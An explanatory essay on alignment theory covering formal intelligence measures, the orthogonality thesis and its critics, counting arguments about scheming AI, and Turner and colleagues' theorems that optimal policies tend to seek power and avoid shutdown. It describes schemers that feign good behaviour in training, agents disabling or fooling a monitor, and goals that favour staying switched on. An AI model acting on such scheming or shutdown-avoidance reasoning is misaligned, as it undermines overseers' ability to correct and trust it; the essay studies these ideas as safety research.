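This is easy to show for a program that uses no random bits, because it produces only one policy, which takes no more bits to describe than the program does. Random bits make it harder, because a 500-bit program that fills a table with a million coin tosses usually produces a policy that takes about a million bits to describe, so the policy's length no longer keeps *g* low. Kosoy expects most such policies not to be very agentic, but this conjecture is unproven.

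Even if the conjecture is true, short programs could produce very capable agents. A program of a few thousand bits might simulate evolution for billions of years. The conjecture would limit the average *g* of the resulting agents to a few thousand, but even a short planner that computes for a very long time has a low *g*. An earlier form of the conjecture, which uses C, limits the average to a multiple of the procedure's cost, including computation, so a procedure that computes for longer could produce higher scores.

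### Comparing a policy with random ones

Kosoy also considers a version of the measure that asks how likely a randomly drawn policy is to do as well:

g′(π) = max over U and M of [ log₂(1 / P) − K(U, M) ]

Here *P* is the probability that a policy drawn from a universal prior over policies does at least as well as π. This resembles Yudkowsky's definition of optimization power, which measures how small a fraction of possible outcomes are at least as good as the one an agent achieved.

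Among the eight weighted policies in the thermostat's room, the best one comes up in one draw in 22, so its log₂(1/P) is about 4.5. Three of the eight do at least as well as the ordinary thermostat, so the thermostat's value is 2.9. "Always on" gets 1 and "always off" gets 0. Describing almost any goal would take more than 4.5 bits, so no policy in this room would get a positive score for the goal of keeping warm.

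The two versions can differ because *g* depends only on the shortest policy that does as well, while *g*′ counts all of them. If 2²⁰ policies of 1,000 bits do as well, their combined probability is about 2⁻⁹⁸⁰, so the first term is 980 for *g*′ and 1,000 for *g*. *g*′ never exceeds *g* by more than a constant, but whether the two always agree to within a constant is an open problem. Kosoy slightly prefers *g* because she doesn't know whether policies can have a *g*′ close to their full length. Another variant averages over goals and machines instead of picking the best pair.

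For g′, one can show that high scores are rare when policies come from the same universal prior:

1. For any one goal and machine, the chance of drawing a policy that ranks in the top fraction *q* of draws is at most *q*.
2. To score above *k* with that goal and machine, a policy has to be in the top 2^(−k − K(U, M)).
3. By Kraft's inequality, the values of 2^(−K(U, M)) for all pairs of goals and machines add up to at most one. The total chance of scoring above *k* is therefore at most 2^(−k).

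Fewer than one in a million policies drawn from the universal prior score above 20. If that prior is the distribution of policies that the reference machine produces from random bits, any other program for drawing policies can raise the chance of exceeding a given score by at most a factor of about two per bit of its length. Fewer than one in a million policies drawn by a 500-bit program would therefore score above 520. This doesn't prove Kosoy's conjecture about *g*, because *g* can be higher than g′.

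### Whether capable agents have definite goals

Kosoy hoped that an agent with a high *g* would have a nearly definite goal. There is no natural way to assign a goal to a rock, but she expected the explanations of a very intelligent policy to agree. She originally conjectured that if two explanations both give a policy a sufficiently high *g*, the best policy for one is almost the best for the other. She soon came to think this formal statement was false, though a different version might hold.

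A critic objected that even a true version wouldn't identify the agent's utility function, since two functions can have the same best policy. Kosoy answered that a machine meant to help someone doesn't need to identify the function, as long as it acts well according to that function. If the same actions are best for two possible goals, the machine can serve both.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives a more precise conjecture for the simplest case, where the prior is known and the policy is AIXI's for some computable utility function. The conjecture is that if the same policy is AIXI's for two utility functions, then near every possible infinite history, one function is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The multiple and the constant may vary from one region of histories to another.

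Commenters on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* showed that this conjecture is false too. If the policy never chooses a certain action, we can change the utility function so that everything after that action is worth zero. The policy is still optimal, but the utility function is different. Kosoy accepted that this makes her statement "obviously false" and suggested ways to repair it.

Another counterexample involves histories that the policy does reach. Suppose utility depends only on *n*, the number of times a green light comes on before anything else happens. One utility function gives 1 − 2^(−n) and another gives 1 − 4^(−n). If pressing a certain button usually turns on the light, always pressing it is the best policy for both. But multiplying one function by a constant and adding another constant can't make it match the other for all large *n*. The commenter who proposed this kind of example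 noted that the policy is very simple, so its *g* is near zero. It may be much harder to find a similar example with an uncomputable policy.

If two goals differ only after an action a person never takes, the difference could still matter to a machine that helps them. For example, a person who can't reach the sea never shows whether they would like to live on a boat. If a more capable helper could take them there, whether it should might depend on which of two goals they have, even though both fit all their past behaviour. Kosoy also expects a goal to become fully determined only as *g* approaches infinity, when the agent already acts optimally and nobody with the same options could do better on its behalf. At lower values of *g*, errors about the goal might cancel out the benefit of the helper's greater ability.

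### Taylor's instrumental measure

Jessica Taylor, one of the researchers who introduced reflective oracles, suggests measuring intelligence before asking about goals. She points out that it would be absurd to call a paperclip-making machine stupid because it makes no staples. Capable paperclip and staple makers would both need energy, and both might try to harvest it from stars. Omohundro argued that nearly all planning agents would pursue aims like this, which are called convergent instrumental goals. Taylor roughly defines an agent as intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve them. Like Legg and Hutter, she would consider many environments, so that an agent isn't marked down for bad luck.

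One could then look for a goal among the differences that remain between equally intelligent agents. In Taylor's example, an agent goes left or right and stays there forever. It assigns a value to each place and always moves to the place with the higher value. If left is worth 3 and right is worth 5, the starting point must be worth 5, because the agent can get 5 from there. The values of left and right can be changed freely, but they determine the value of the starting point. The free values work like a goal, even if the agent has no separate utility function. Other changes might make the agent less intelligent, such as making it sometimes stop to dig a ditch and fill it in again, which would waste energy it could have used.

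Taylor doesn't regard the definition as final and raises several difficulties. An agent that wants to die as quickly as possible won't accumulate energy, however cleverly it plans, and neither will a very impatient agent. An extremely patient one might spend too much energy on unlikely ways to prevent the end of the universe.

Some goals could also raise an agent's score by accident. Taylor imagines agents that believe in Newtonian physics and want to arrange matter in patterns that happen to work as quantum computers. They would gain far more computing power than other Newtonian agents, although they wouldn't know why.

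One commenter objected that Omohundro's drives apply only when an agent acts repeatedly, while an agent can also show intelligence in a single move. An agent that answers one maths question has no use for more energy afterwards. Taylor replied that she was mainly interested in AI systems that could have large effects, such as inventing new technology, and that these systems would act many times. She added that scoring a single answer by its accuracy would bring back the original problem with the system that gives wrong answers on purpose. She suggested that if such a system can be intelligent, there might be a corresponding measure for single moves.

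Another commenter proposed measuring how wide a range of goals an agent could reach. Taylor asked whether a paperclip maker can reach a state without many paperclips, since it would never try to. One could ask what the rest of its program would do with a different goal, but only if the goal is stored in a separate part. The commenter suggested counting a goal if the agent could learn to achieve it through training. This measures what the agent could become, which may differ from what it can do now.

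An agent can score high on either Taylor's measure or Kosoy's and low on the other. Suppose an agent wants to be switched off but has to solve a very hard puzzle to reach the switch. Kosoy's *g* can be high for this agent if only long programs solve the puzzle as well as it does, but the agent scores low on Taylor's measure because it gathers no resources. A planner with a short program that computes for a billion years could gather enormous resources, but its *g* would be low unless computing time counts.

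Taylor's measure also requires a list of instrumental goals and a way to weigh them. One agent might have more energy and another more computing power, and which one is better off could depend on their goals. A third commenter suggested that agents with the same overall capability may control different parts of their surroundings, and that their abilities overlap only when they control a great deal. If so, the measure would work best for very powerful agents. Even then, it would favour an agent that hoards energy for its own sake over an equally capable one that uses it to make paperclips.

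## Whether any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence

When Taylor compares paperclip makers with staple makers, she assumes that equally capable agents can want different things. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated this assumption as a general claim, the orthogonality thesis. He holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle be combined with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, such as calculating digits of pi forever or counting the grains of sand on an island. Bostrom treats intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at almost every point.

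Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* sets out a weak and a strong form of Yudkowsky's version. The weak form is that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The strong form adds that an agent with a given goal need not be any more complicated or less efficient than the goal itself requires. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make many paperclips, and they would keep eating while they did it. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake faces the same factual questions, so it should be able to do at least as well.

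It is easy to confuse three claims here. For the brick-stacking machine, they are:

- **Existence.** Some possible agent is highly intelligent and wants only to stack bricks.
- **Cost.** Wanting bricks adds no complexity or inefficiency beyond what the goal itself requires.
- **Frequency.** A highly intelligent agent is no less likely to want only bricks than a dull one is.

Bostrom's thesis and Yudkowsky's weak form claim only that such agents can exist, and the strong form adds the claim about difficulty. None of these claims covers how often such agents will arise. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people wrongly infer from the possibility of such agents that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. This objection is fair against anyone who cites Bostrom's thesis as evidence about which machines people will build. Bostrom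 notes that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a machine a chosen goal might still be hard in practice.

The thesis also depends on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom uses the word for skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational, but the man could still plan very well. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, an agent could be unable to understand them and still be very good at getting what it wants.

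### Goals that do not fit

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong accepts that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be stupid might start out clever but would not stay clever for long. Another might want to prove a statement that a more intelligent version of itself could not prove. The exception matters only for agents embedded in their world, because an agent outside its world could go on wanting to be stupid without ever becoming so.

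Armstrong also leaves out goals that are too complex to use. No agent could function if writing down its goal took five planets' worth of material, or if checking the goal took twenty years each time. Bostrom adds an exception for very simple systems, which may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. Arbital excludes goals that specify the agent's reasons as well as the result, such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips.

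Impossible goals are a less clear case. Nobody could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, even for money, so Yudkowsky's strong form doesn't cover this goal. Armstrong thinks an agent can still have an impossible goal. For instance, it could search for a disproof of a basic law of logic, and mathematicians have occasionally tried something close to that.

The thesis would become empty if enough kinds of goals were excluded from it. A commenter on Arbital's page asks about circular preferences, like those of Omohundro's driver who keeps circling between three cities. Defenders usually say that these don't count as goals. The commenter points out that if "goals" just means whatever goals powerful agents can have, the thesis is true by definition. The reply is that the practical arguments need only a few particular goals to remain possible. If one very intelligent agent could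 want paperclips and another could want what is good for people, it doesn't matter to those arguments whether a third could have circular preferences.

### From AIXI to machines that could exist

Armstrong begins his argument for existence with AIXI, which maximises whatever reward signal it receives. Someone who wants AIXI to pursue a goal can attach a reward to it, provided that the goal is measurable. One can also replace the reward in AIXI's formula with any computable utility function *u* over histories:

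aₖ = arg max_a max_π Σ_μ w(μ | h) E(u | π, μ, h, a)

The last term is the expected utility in environment μ if the agent takes action *a* after history *h* and then follows policy π. If the agent lives for a fixed number of cycles and has finitely many possible actions and perceptions, there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so at least one has the highest expected utility. Every such utility function therefore has an optimal agent.

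The proof shows less about intelligence than it seems to, since the optimal agent for the goal of going left as often as possible scores close to zero on Kosoy's measure. The proof also covers only goals that depend on the agent's history of actions and perceptions. An agent could value a camera image of many stacked bricks, for example, but it might achieve that goal by putting a photograph in front of the camera. Arbital accepts that it would be hard to make AIXI care about objects in the world, such as large diamonds, but its thesis requires only that some other design can care about them.

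The next step replaces AIXI with a computable agent. Given a computable model of its world, a program can try every plan up to some length and keep the best one. The search works the same way for any computable utility function, so this step can also be proved. But with two possible actions per step, there are about 10³⁰ plans of 100 steps, too many for any real machine to try.

Armstrong extends this to physically possible machines with a thought experiment. Suppose an agent like AIXI, with unlimited resources, has a goal *G* in our world and must achieve it by designing a machine that could exist here. It would design the most effective machine that physics allows. That machine could exist even though its designer couldn't, so an intelligent machine with goal *G* is possible.

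This thought experiment is a plausibility argument. Among all machines that fit in a room, one must be the best at stacking bricks, but that doesn't show it would be as capable as the best machine for some other purpose. The best brick-stacker might also have a goal other than stacking bricks, because the designer would build a machine with a different goal if it happened to stack more of them.

Armstrong lists what someone who denies that any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence has to believe. If no efficient machine can have goal *G*, then a society that spends a million years and huge resources trying to design one must fail, and no training or evolution can produce one. The society could not even pursue *G* efficiently itself, since it would then be an efficient agent with that goal. Armstrong thinks this last consequence contradicts everything known about human nature.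 People do work hard at almost anything for good pay, but a society paid to pursue *G* pursues it as a means. The example therefore supports the existence of agents that want *G* for its own sake only if whatever can be pursued as a means can be pursued just as effectively as an end.

Armstrong then considers which machines people could build, assuming they could build human-level AI. One design pairs an agent that values its own survival with a simple monitor that punishes it for neglecting *G*, like a person obeying someone with a gun. This works only while the agent can't disable or fool the monitor. In another design, a human-level machine with goal *G* asks a superintelligent question-answering system what each possible action would lead to, then chooses the action that serves *G* best. If no superintelligence could have goal *G*, such question-answering systems would have to be impossible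 too. Armstrong says his arguments don't prove the thesis for machines people could build, though they make it more likely. For these machines he defends a weaker claim, that high intelligence constrains final goals very little.

### The strong form as an equation

Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, interprets Yudkowsky's strong form as a claim about program length:

K(agent) ≈ K(intelligence) + K(goal) + c

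Here K(intelligence) is the complexity of a planner at a given level, K(goal) is the complexity of the goal, and *c* is a constant.

If agents came from a universal prior, the equation implies that each agent's weight would be roughly a constant times 2^(−K(intelligence)) times 2^(−K(goal)). Goals with short descriptions would be much more common than goals with long ones, but each goal would make up the same share of agents at every level of intelligence, so learning that an agent was intelligent would give no information about its goal.

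Half of the equation follows from rewriting agents as devices. If a planner accepts every goal as an input, the agent's description is never much longer than the planner's and the goal's combined. But it can be much shorter if the planner and the goal share structure. Taylor gives the example of a mind that understands the world through certain algebraic structures and can therefore compactly represent goals stated in terms of them.

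Suppose one planner takes 2,000 bits, and another takes 3,000 because it includes 1,000 bits of geometry. The goal of stacking bricks takes 200 bits. The goal of arranging them into regular solids takes 1,200, of which 1,000 define the same geometry. According to the equation, the first goal should be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as common as the second with either planner. But the second goal adds only 200 bits to the planner that already contains geometry, so the two goals are about equally common with that planner.

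Shared structure therefore makes the equation false, along with the claim about frequency that follows from it. The claim that no goal needs extra complexity still holds, because shared structure only makes some combinations shorter than the equation predicts.

Program length also doesn't measure running time, so a planner that accepts any goal might be slower than one built around a particular goal. Paul Christiano raises several possibilities of this kind in comments on Arbital's page. A large system might have to spend constant effort stopping its internal processes from multiplying for their own sake, and a system whose only goal was to expand could save some of that effort. Pursuing goals about the outside world might always take more resources than pursuing goals about sense data. A system also needs space to store and communicate its goal, and complex goals need more of it. He considers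 the existence of unbounded agents with any goal to be the only robust argument for the thesis, and notes that it doesn't address efficiency.

Christiano also estimates how much a small loss of efficiency would matter. If two projects compete and luck typically changes each one's productivity by a factor of two, a project with a 5% disadvantage would still win about 48% of the time, and one with a 50% disadvantage would win about 24% of the time. The strong form could therefore be slightly false without much practical effect, but nobody has measured how large the loss would be.

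Sceptics also object that Yudkowsky's arguments would prove too much, since a similar argument might show that highly intelligent minds can believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital concedes this for the argument from the number of possible minds, which can support at most a very weak version of the thesis. The objection is weaker against the argument from paid paperclip makers, because someone who miscounts will also make mistakes in science and engineering, whereas a preference for paperclips affects only how an agent ranks the results of its plans.

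### Taylor's Obliqueness Thesis

Taylor rejects the strong form, but she also rejects what she calls the Diagonality Thesis, that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. In her view, agents do not divide neatly into values that stay fixed and beliefs that converge as the agents think more. Some parts of an agent, which she calls oblique, change with intelligence but do not become the same in all agents.

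Her main argument concerns agents with limited computing power. Perfect Bayesian reasoning and maximisation of expected utility take far too much computation in a complex world, so every real agent uses shortcuts. Less intelligent agents will usually have inconsistent preferences that no utility function can describe, and more intelligent agents will tend to repair these inconsistencies because other agents can exploit them. Values therefore change with intelligence, and an agent that kept badly inconsistent values would be limited in how intelligent it could become.

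Removing inconsistencies from an agent's preferences restricts their form more than their content. Omohundro's driver can become consistent by settling on any of the three cities. Becoming consistent gives an agent no reason to prefer Memphis to Chicago, or bricks to paperclips.

Taylor replies by pointing to logical induction, an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Programs bet on the statements in a market, and a theorem prover gradually settles the bets. The probabilities of statements that can never be proved or disproved can end up almost anywhere, so beliefs don't fully converge, but the algorithm still revises these probabilities to fit the others. An agent that assigned probabilities to statements about how good an outcome is would revise its values in the same way.

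One commenter answers that if an undecidable statement affects which action is best, the goal itself is hard. Yudkowsky's strong form already allows for hard goals. This is a good reply for an agent whose goal is an explicit program, such as one that counts the bricks in an image. Further thought may help that agent count the bricks but won't change what it is counting. The reply is less convincing for agents that have no such program, and Taylor doubts that human brains have a separate values component that language and reflection don't change.

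### Trading beliefs against values

Taylor's second argument is that one can often exchange a difference in beliefs for a difference in values. Suppose a machine can stack bricks in a shed or in a yard. In the shed, 5 bricks will stay up whatever the weather. In the yard, 6 will stay up if it is calm and none if it is windy. The first agent in the table thinks the chance of wind is one third and values every brick equally. The second thinks the chance is one half but values bricks half as much in a windy world as in a calm one.

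| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of wind | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Value of the shed if windy | 5 | 2.5 |
| Value of the shed if calm | 5 | 5 |
| Value of the yard if windy | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the yard if calm | 6 | 6 |
| Expected value of the shed | 5 | 3.75 |
| Expected value of the yard | 4 | 3 |

Both choose the shed. The second agent's expected values are exactly three quarters of the first's, so the two would also agree about any other option whose value changed in the same way. In general, one can multiply the probability of each world *w* by a positive factor f(w), rescale the probabilities by their total *Z*, and divide the utilities in that world by the same factor:

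Σ_w [P(w) f(w) / Z] × [U(w, a) / f(w)] = (1/Z) Σ_w P(w) U(w, a)

The factors cancel, and dividing every option's expected utility by *Z* doesn't change which is highest. Taylor concludes that if intelligence constrains beliefs, it is unlikely to leave values entirely free, since behaviour alone doesn't distinguish the two. She points out that Yudkowsky's own example relies on such an exchange, replacing a desire for paperclips with a belief that aliens will pay for them.

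However, the exchange makes the second agent's goal more complicated, because its utility function has to refer to the weather as well as the number of bricks. Evidence can also lead the two agents to choose differently. If they face the same choice every day and learn that the wind blows one day in three, their probabilities will come to agree, but the second will still count windy bricks at half value. If the shed then held only 4.5 bricks, it would be worth 4.5 to the first agent and 3.75 to the second, against 4 for the yard, so the first would choose the shed and the second would choose the yard.

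A defender of orthogonality can therefore say that intelligence corrects beliefs that evidence can test but does not change values or untestable beliefs. Taylor considers this reply but doubts that anyone can make this distinction, because untestable beliefs also change in logical induction. She thinks the argument from exchange is weaker than the one about limited computing power.

### Goals stated in outdated concepts

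An agent has to state its goal in terms of some theory of what exists, and more intelligent agents tend to have more accurate theories. Human desires evolved long before anyone knew about atoms or relativity. Sometimes a new theory only adds detail to the old one, and the goal carries over. But an agent might discover that a house has more rooms than its map shows, and that they are connected differently. If its goal was to keep the middle room warm, it has to decide which room now counts as the middle one.

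Taylor knows of no satisfactory rule for such decisions. Choosing the translation that distorts the old concepts least would require a measure of distortion, and the choice among the many possible measures seems to be a matter of preference. She suspects that paperclips look most like a natural category at around human-level intelligence, and says she would change her mind about the argument if someone found a good method of translation. A commenter replies that the failure to find one so far is very weak evidence that none exists.

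The argument doesn't show that agents end up with the same goal, even if every translation is partly arbitrary. Two agents that learn the same physics could translate "brick" differently, but an agent that wanted bricks would still have no reason to start wanting paperclips.

Taylor pictures the relation between values and intelligence as an angle, where 90 degrees is full independence and zero is complete convergence. She guesses that the true angle is about 3 degrees, though she admits it is unclear what the number would measure. One commenter suggests 60 degrees and argues that none of her arguments refutes the weak form of the thesis. The commenter thinks arbitrarily intelligent agents could have any coherent utility function whose concepts match reality closely enough. None of Taylor's arguments rules this out for every goal, and she says paperclip maximisers seem possible.

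### The view that goals converge

Some philosophers and AI researchers have argued that intelligent agents will converge on a shared morality. Armstrong cites the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who held that consistency requires every agent to respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. Armstrong replies that the idea sounds plausible for "rational beings" but ridiculous for "superefficient algorithms". He repeats a commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry.

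He also argues that agents would resist convergence, just as Omohundro's chess robot would resist valuing checkers, and would try to build successors that share their goals. Bostrom lists some exceptions, such as an agent that might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they will trust it. But such exceptions depend on the agent's circumstances and don't lead every agent to the same goal. Armstrong adds that if agents do fail to preserve their goals, accidents could make those goals more varied rather than more alike.

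*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, defends a different kind of convergence, drawn from the philosopher Nick Land. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist and doesn't expect intelligent machines to be kind. It argues that when agents compete and improve themselves, the winners will increasingly pursue intelligence for its own sake, because an agent that wants paperclips must keep translating "paperclip" into its latest theory of the world, while an agent that wants to become more intelligent avoids most of that work.

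This is a claim about frequency, so it is compatible with the weak form of the thesis. Its strength depends on how much translation slows an agent's growth and how long the competition lasts. If translation slowed growth by 1% per generation, the agent's size relative to a rival's would fall to about 37% of its starting value after 100 generations, and to 0.004% after 1,000. But an agent that wants intelligence for its own sake may also waste resources on thinking that doesn't help it compete. The essay doesn't estimate the size of either effect. One commenter notes that ants have been very successful without much intelligence, and suggests that huge numbers of simple, quickly changing agents might defeat a few clever ones. The reply is that ants are not competing with humans for control of the world, and that humans could change the ants' surroundings faster than the ants could adapt.

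An agent with a narrow goal might also defeat all its rivals before selection had time to work, which the essay treats as the strongest objection. It answers that keeping control would still take a great deal of intelligence, since the agent would have to repair itself, watch for new threats and police its descendants. The agent would therefore have a strong reason to become more intelligent, but it could do so to serve the same narrow goal.

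The essay names several findings that would count against its view. One would be that capable systems keep their original training goals through large changes in how they understand the world. Another would be that, in complex environments, agents seeking intelligence regularly lose to agents with narrow goals.

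## What most goals or most agents would be like

A single example would show that an agent can be intelligent and want only bricks. A claim about what most agents would be like also requires a measure, which is a rule that assigns each group of agents a share of the total.

Bertrand's paradox shows how much a probability can depend on the measure. A triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle.

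| How to draw the chord | When it is longer than a side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | The second point lies in the third of the circle opposite the first | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point on a random radius and draw the chord through it at right angles | The point lies on the inner half of the radius | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the chord | The point lies within half a radius of the centre, which is a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

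Each method makes a uniform choice, but of a different thing. The question has no answer until someone says how to draw the chord.

Goals raise the same problem. Suppose a machine wants to pave a square patio, and we know only that the patio will be at most 10 metres wide. The chance that it wants less than 25 square metres is one half if all widths are equally likely, but one quarter if all areas are equally likely.

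### Drawing a goal at random

Weighting goals by program length may not avoid the problem, even though it applies one rule to every goal that a program can express. In a 2026 online argument that used AIXI as an example, one person imagined filling AIXI's utility function with a randomly drawn program, with shorter programs more likely, and offered to bet at 999,999 to 1 that the result would not be an AIXI devoted to anime catgirls. The other replied that the probability is undefined because utility functions have no single correct encoding, but accepted that some encodings look stranger than others.

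The bet is still fairly safe. Suppose the catgirl goal takes 500 bits to specify on an ordinary reference machine. To have a probability of one in a million, it would have to take only about 20 bits on some other machine. By the invariance theorem, an interpreter that runs the other machine's programs on the ordinary one would then need at least 480 bits, so the designer of the other machine must have built most of the goal into that machine.

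The person offering the bet also claimed that goals friendly to humans are rare under almost any measure, unless someone puts very specific information into the measure. The other person objected that this is a counting argument about counting arguments. But a bound on programs that draw goals at random supports part of the claim without counting measures. As with programs that draw policies, an n-bit program can give any set of goals a probability of at most about 2ⁿ times the set's weight under the universal prior. If the friendly goals had a total weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, a 100-bit program could not raise their probability much above 2⁻⁹⁰⁰.

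Nobody knows how much total weight a universal prior gives to goals that would leave humans alive. Building catgirls is one narrow goal, but many different goals could result in human survival. The goal of only going left has a very short description, and a machine with that goal might leave people alone or might remove anyone who could stop it. To find out how common dangerous goals are, one has to work out what agents would do to achieve each goal.

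This limit is also weak for systems that learn from large amounts of data, because the program's length includes the data. For a system trained on a terabyte of human text, the length could be as high as 8 trillion bits, and the limit then rules out almost nothing. Gyges makes a similar point in *Counting Arguments and AI*, which compares counting arguments about AI with creationist ones. Creationists calculate tiny odds, such as one in 10¹⁵⁰, that some part of an organism would form by chance, but evolution modifies parts that already work. The proteins for seeing red and green, for example, are about 96% similar. Gyges argues that AI developers also start from existing systems and human data, rather than drawing from the space of all possible minds.

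This is a good objection to treating AI development as a random draw, but it doesn't show that training on human data produces human goals. A machine that wanted only bricks would also benefit from learning what people value, because this would help it predict them.

### The comparison with overfitting

The usual counting argument about AI starts from the vast number of goals that a very intelligent system could have. Only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival, so unless we have a specific reason to expect one of those, the system's goal will probably be incompatible with it. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith describes a narrower version about schemers, systems that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer, while other systems need fairly specific goals to earn high reward, so there are "more" schemers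 that do well in training.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that neural networks will overfit, fitting their training examples without learning the pattern behind them. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answer to all 992 sums. By a rough calculation, only about one in 10^185,000,000 of these functions gets more than half of the other sums right. Yet the network learned to answer sums it had not seen.

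Networks can also represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained "poisoned" networks by rewarding them for failing on examples outside the training set. These networks classified the training examples almost perfectly and did no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training could have produced such a network, but it produced one that classified 98.5% of new examples correctly.

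Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every outcome equal probability when there is no reason to favour any. They also doubt that trained networks have a separate "goal slot" that training could fill with any goal. AIXI has such a slot, but a network may only have learned habits that people find convenient to describe as a goal. Even a system that searches for the plan with the best score need not pursue that score creatively. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital program that generates surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier trained on past cases rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If it searched through more plans, it would probably find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than start blackmailing administrators.

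Several commenters replied that the comparison with overfitting counts functions when it should count parameter settings. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, and many settings can produce the same function. Suppose a million settings produce one simple function and a thousand complicated functions have one setting each. The simple function is only one of 1,001, but it accounts for 99.9% of the settings. Someone who counts settings can therefore predict that networks will learn the general pattern.

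One commenter argued that a counting argument weighted in this way still applies to goals, and that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". A program might contain a planner and the words "the goal is", followed by whatever random bits are in memory. If specifying helpfulness takes 300 bits, only one in 2³⁰⁰ of these programs has that goal. This is the padding argument for the universal prior, applied to goals. Training wouldn't remove the other goals if the planner could work out that giving the right answers in training served all of them.

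The argument therefore assumes a system that understands its own training and can plan around it. The commenter accepted that counting arguments are negligible evidence if such scheming is not a realistic possibility. They also accepted that deception takes extra computation, since a deceiver must track both the truth and its story, so a prior that penalises slow programs would count against schemers.

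Another commenter claimed more broadly that "for all measures that seem reasonable", AI systems will care about something other than what humans value. A critic asked what counting goals adds once they are weighted. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but a guess close to 60% is very likely to be right. The critic also cited an experiment in which researchers trained a program to collect a coin always placed at the right-hand end of a video game level. The program learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this, although countless strange rules would also have fitted those examples.

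The coin experiment shows that training can pick out an intended goal from a great many alternatives. But the program was far too simple to pretend to have that goal, so the experiment doesn't test the case where every goal leads to good behaviour in training. Both sides also rely on a claim about how training weights the possibilities, and an unweighted count can't establish that claim.

Belrose and Pope put the chance that future systems will become schemers without anyone intending it at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting the counting argument does not justify such a low number, because a bad argument for a claim is not evidence against it. Belrose and Pope also give reasons that concern how training works and do not depend on the counting argument. For example, they cite evidence that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer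 would have to change its behaviour dramatically on noticing a subtle cue.

### Keeping options open

Another approach is to count goals to find which actions are best for most of them. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a theorem about this for environments with a finite number of states, where a reward function gives each state a number. They considered every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states, and compared how many of these reassignments make each action optimal.

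Suppose an agent can go left or right. Left leads to a single end state, A, where the agent stays forever. Right leads to a junction, from which the agent can choose one of three end states, B, C or D. The agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, so only the end state matters. If the four end states have different rewards, there are 24 ways to rank them:

1. A is the best end state in 6 of the 24 rankings. Going left is optimal in these.
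2. B, C or D is the best in the other 18, so going right is optimal in 3/4 of the rankings.
3. The sizes of the rewards make no difference, because relabelling them only changes which state gets which.

The proof of the general theorem uses a similar symmetry. If a reward function makes left optimal, swapping the rewards of A and B makes right optimal. Each relabelling that makes left optimal is therefore paired with one that makes right optimal, so left can't be optimal under more relabellings than right. The theorem requires only that the larger set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of the smaller one, and that neither set shares states with the remaining outcomes.

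If A represents being switched off, most relabellings favour staying on. With 1,000 other end states instead of three, the share favouring staying on would be 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. Turner and colleagues apply the theorem to the video game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities. Avoiding immediate death is best for most reward functions, even though most of these functions have nothing to do with Pac-Man's normal score.

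Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the reward that an optimal agent could expect to collect from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward available from state *s*, with rewards discounted by γ for each cycle of delay, and R(s) is the reward for already being there. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, state A has a power of 1/2. The junction has a power of 3/4, which is the average value of the highest of three such numbers.

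Turner and colleagues prove by counterexample that more power doesn't always make an action better for most goals. In a similar example, a traveller can take one road to an inn, where they can stay or continue to either of two villages, or another road straight to the villages. The inn has a power of 3/4 because it leaves three options, while the direct road leaves two and leads to a power of 2/3. But staying at the inn is best for only a third of reward functions, and for the rest, going there is a detour.

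### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem gives every relabelling of a reward function equal weight, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge may not match how likely people are to specify each one. The universal prior could give a different answer. In the example with four end states, suppose the goal of reaching A takes 10 bits to describe and the goals of reaching B, C and D take 12 bits each. A's goal has 4/7 of the total weight, so left is optimal with probability of about 57%.

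Adding more end states in which the agent is on need not make most goals favour staying on. A language might use one bit to specify whether the agent should be on or off, and ten more bits to choose among 1,024 ways of being on. Being off would then have half of the total weight, whereas equal weights on all 1,025 end states would give it less than 0.1%. So even where the theorem holds, whether most goals favour staying on depends on the measure.

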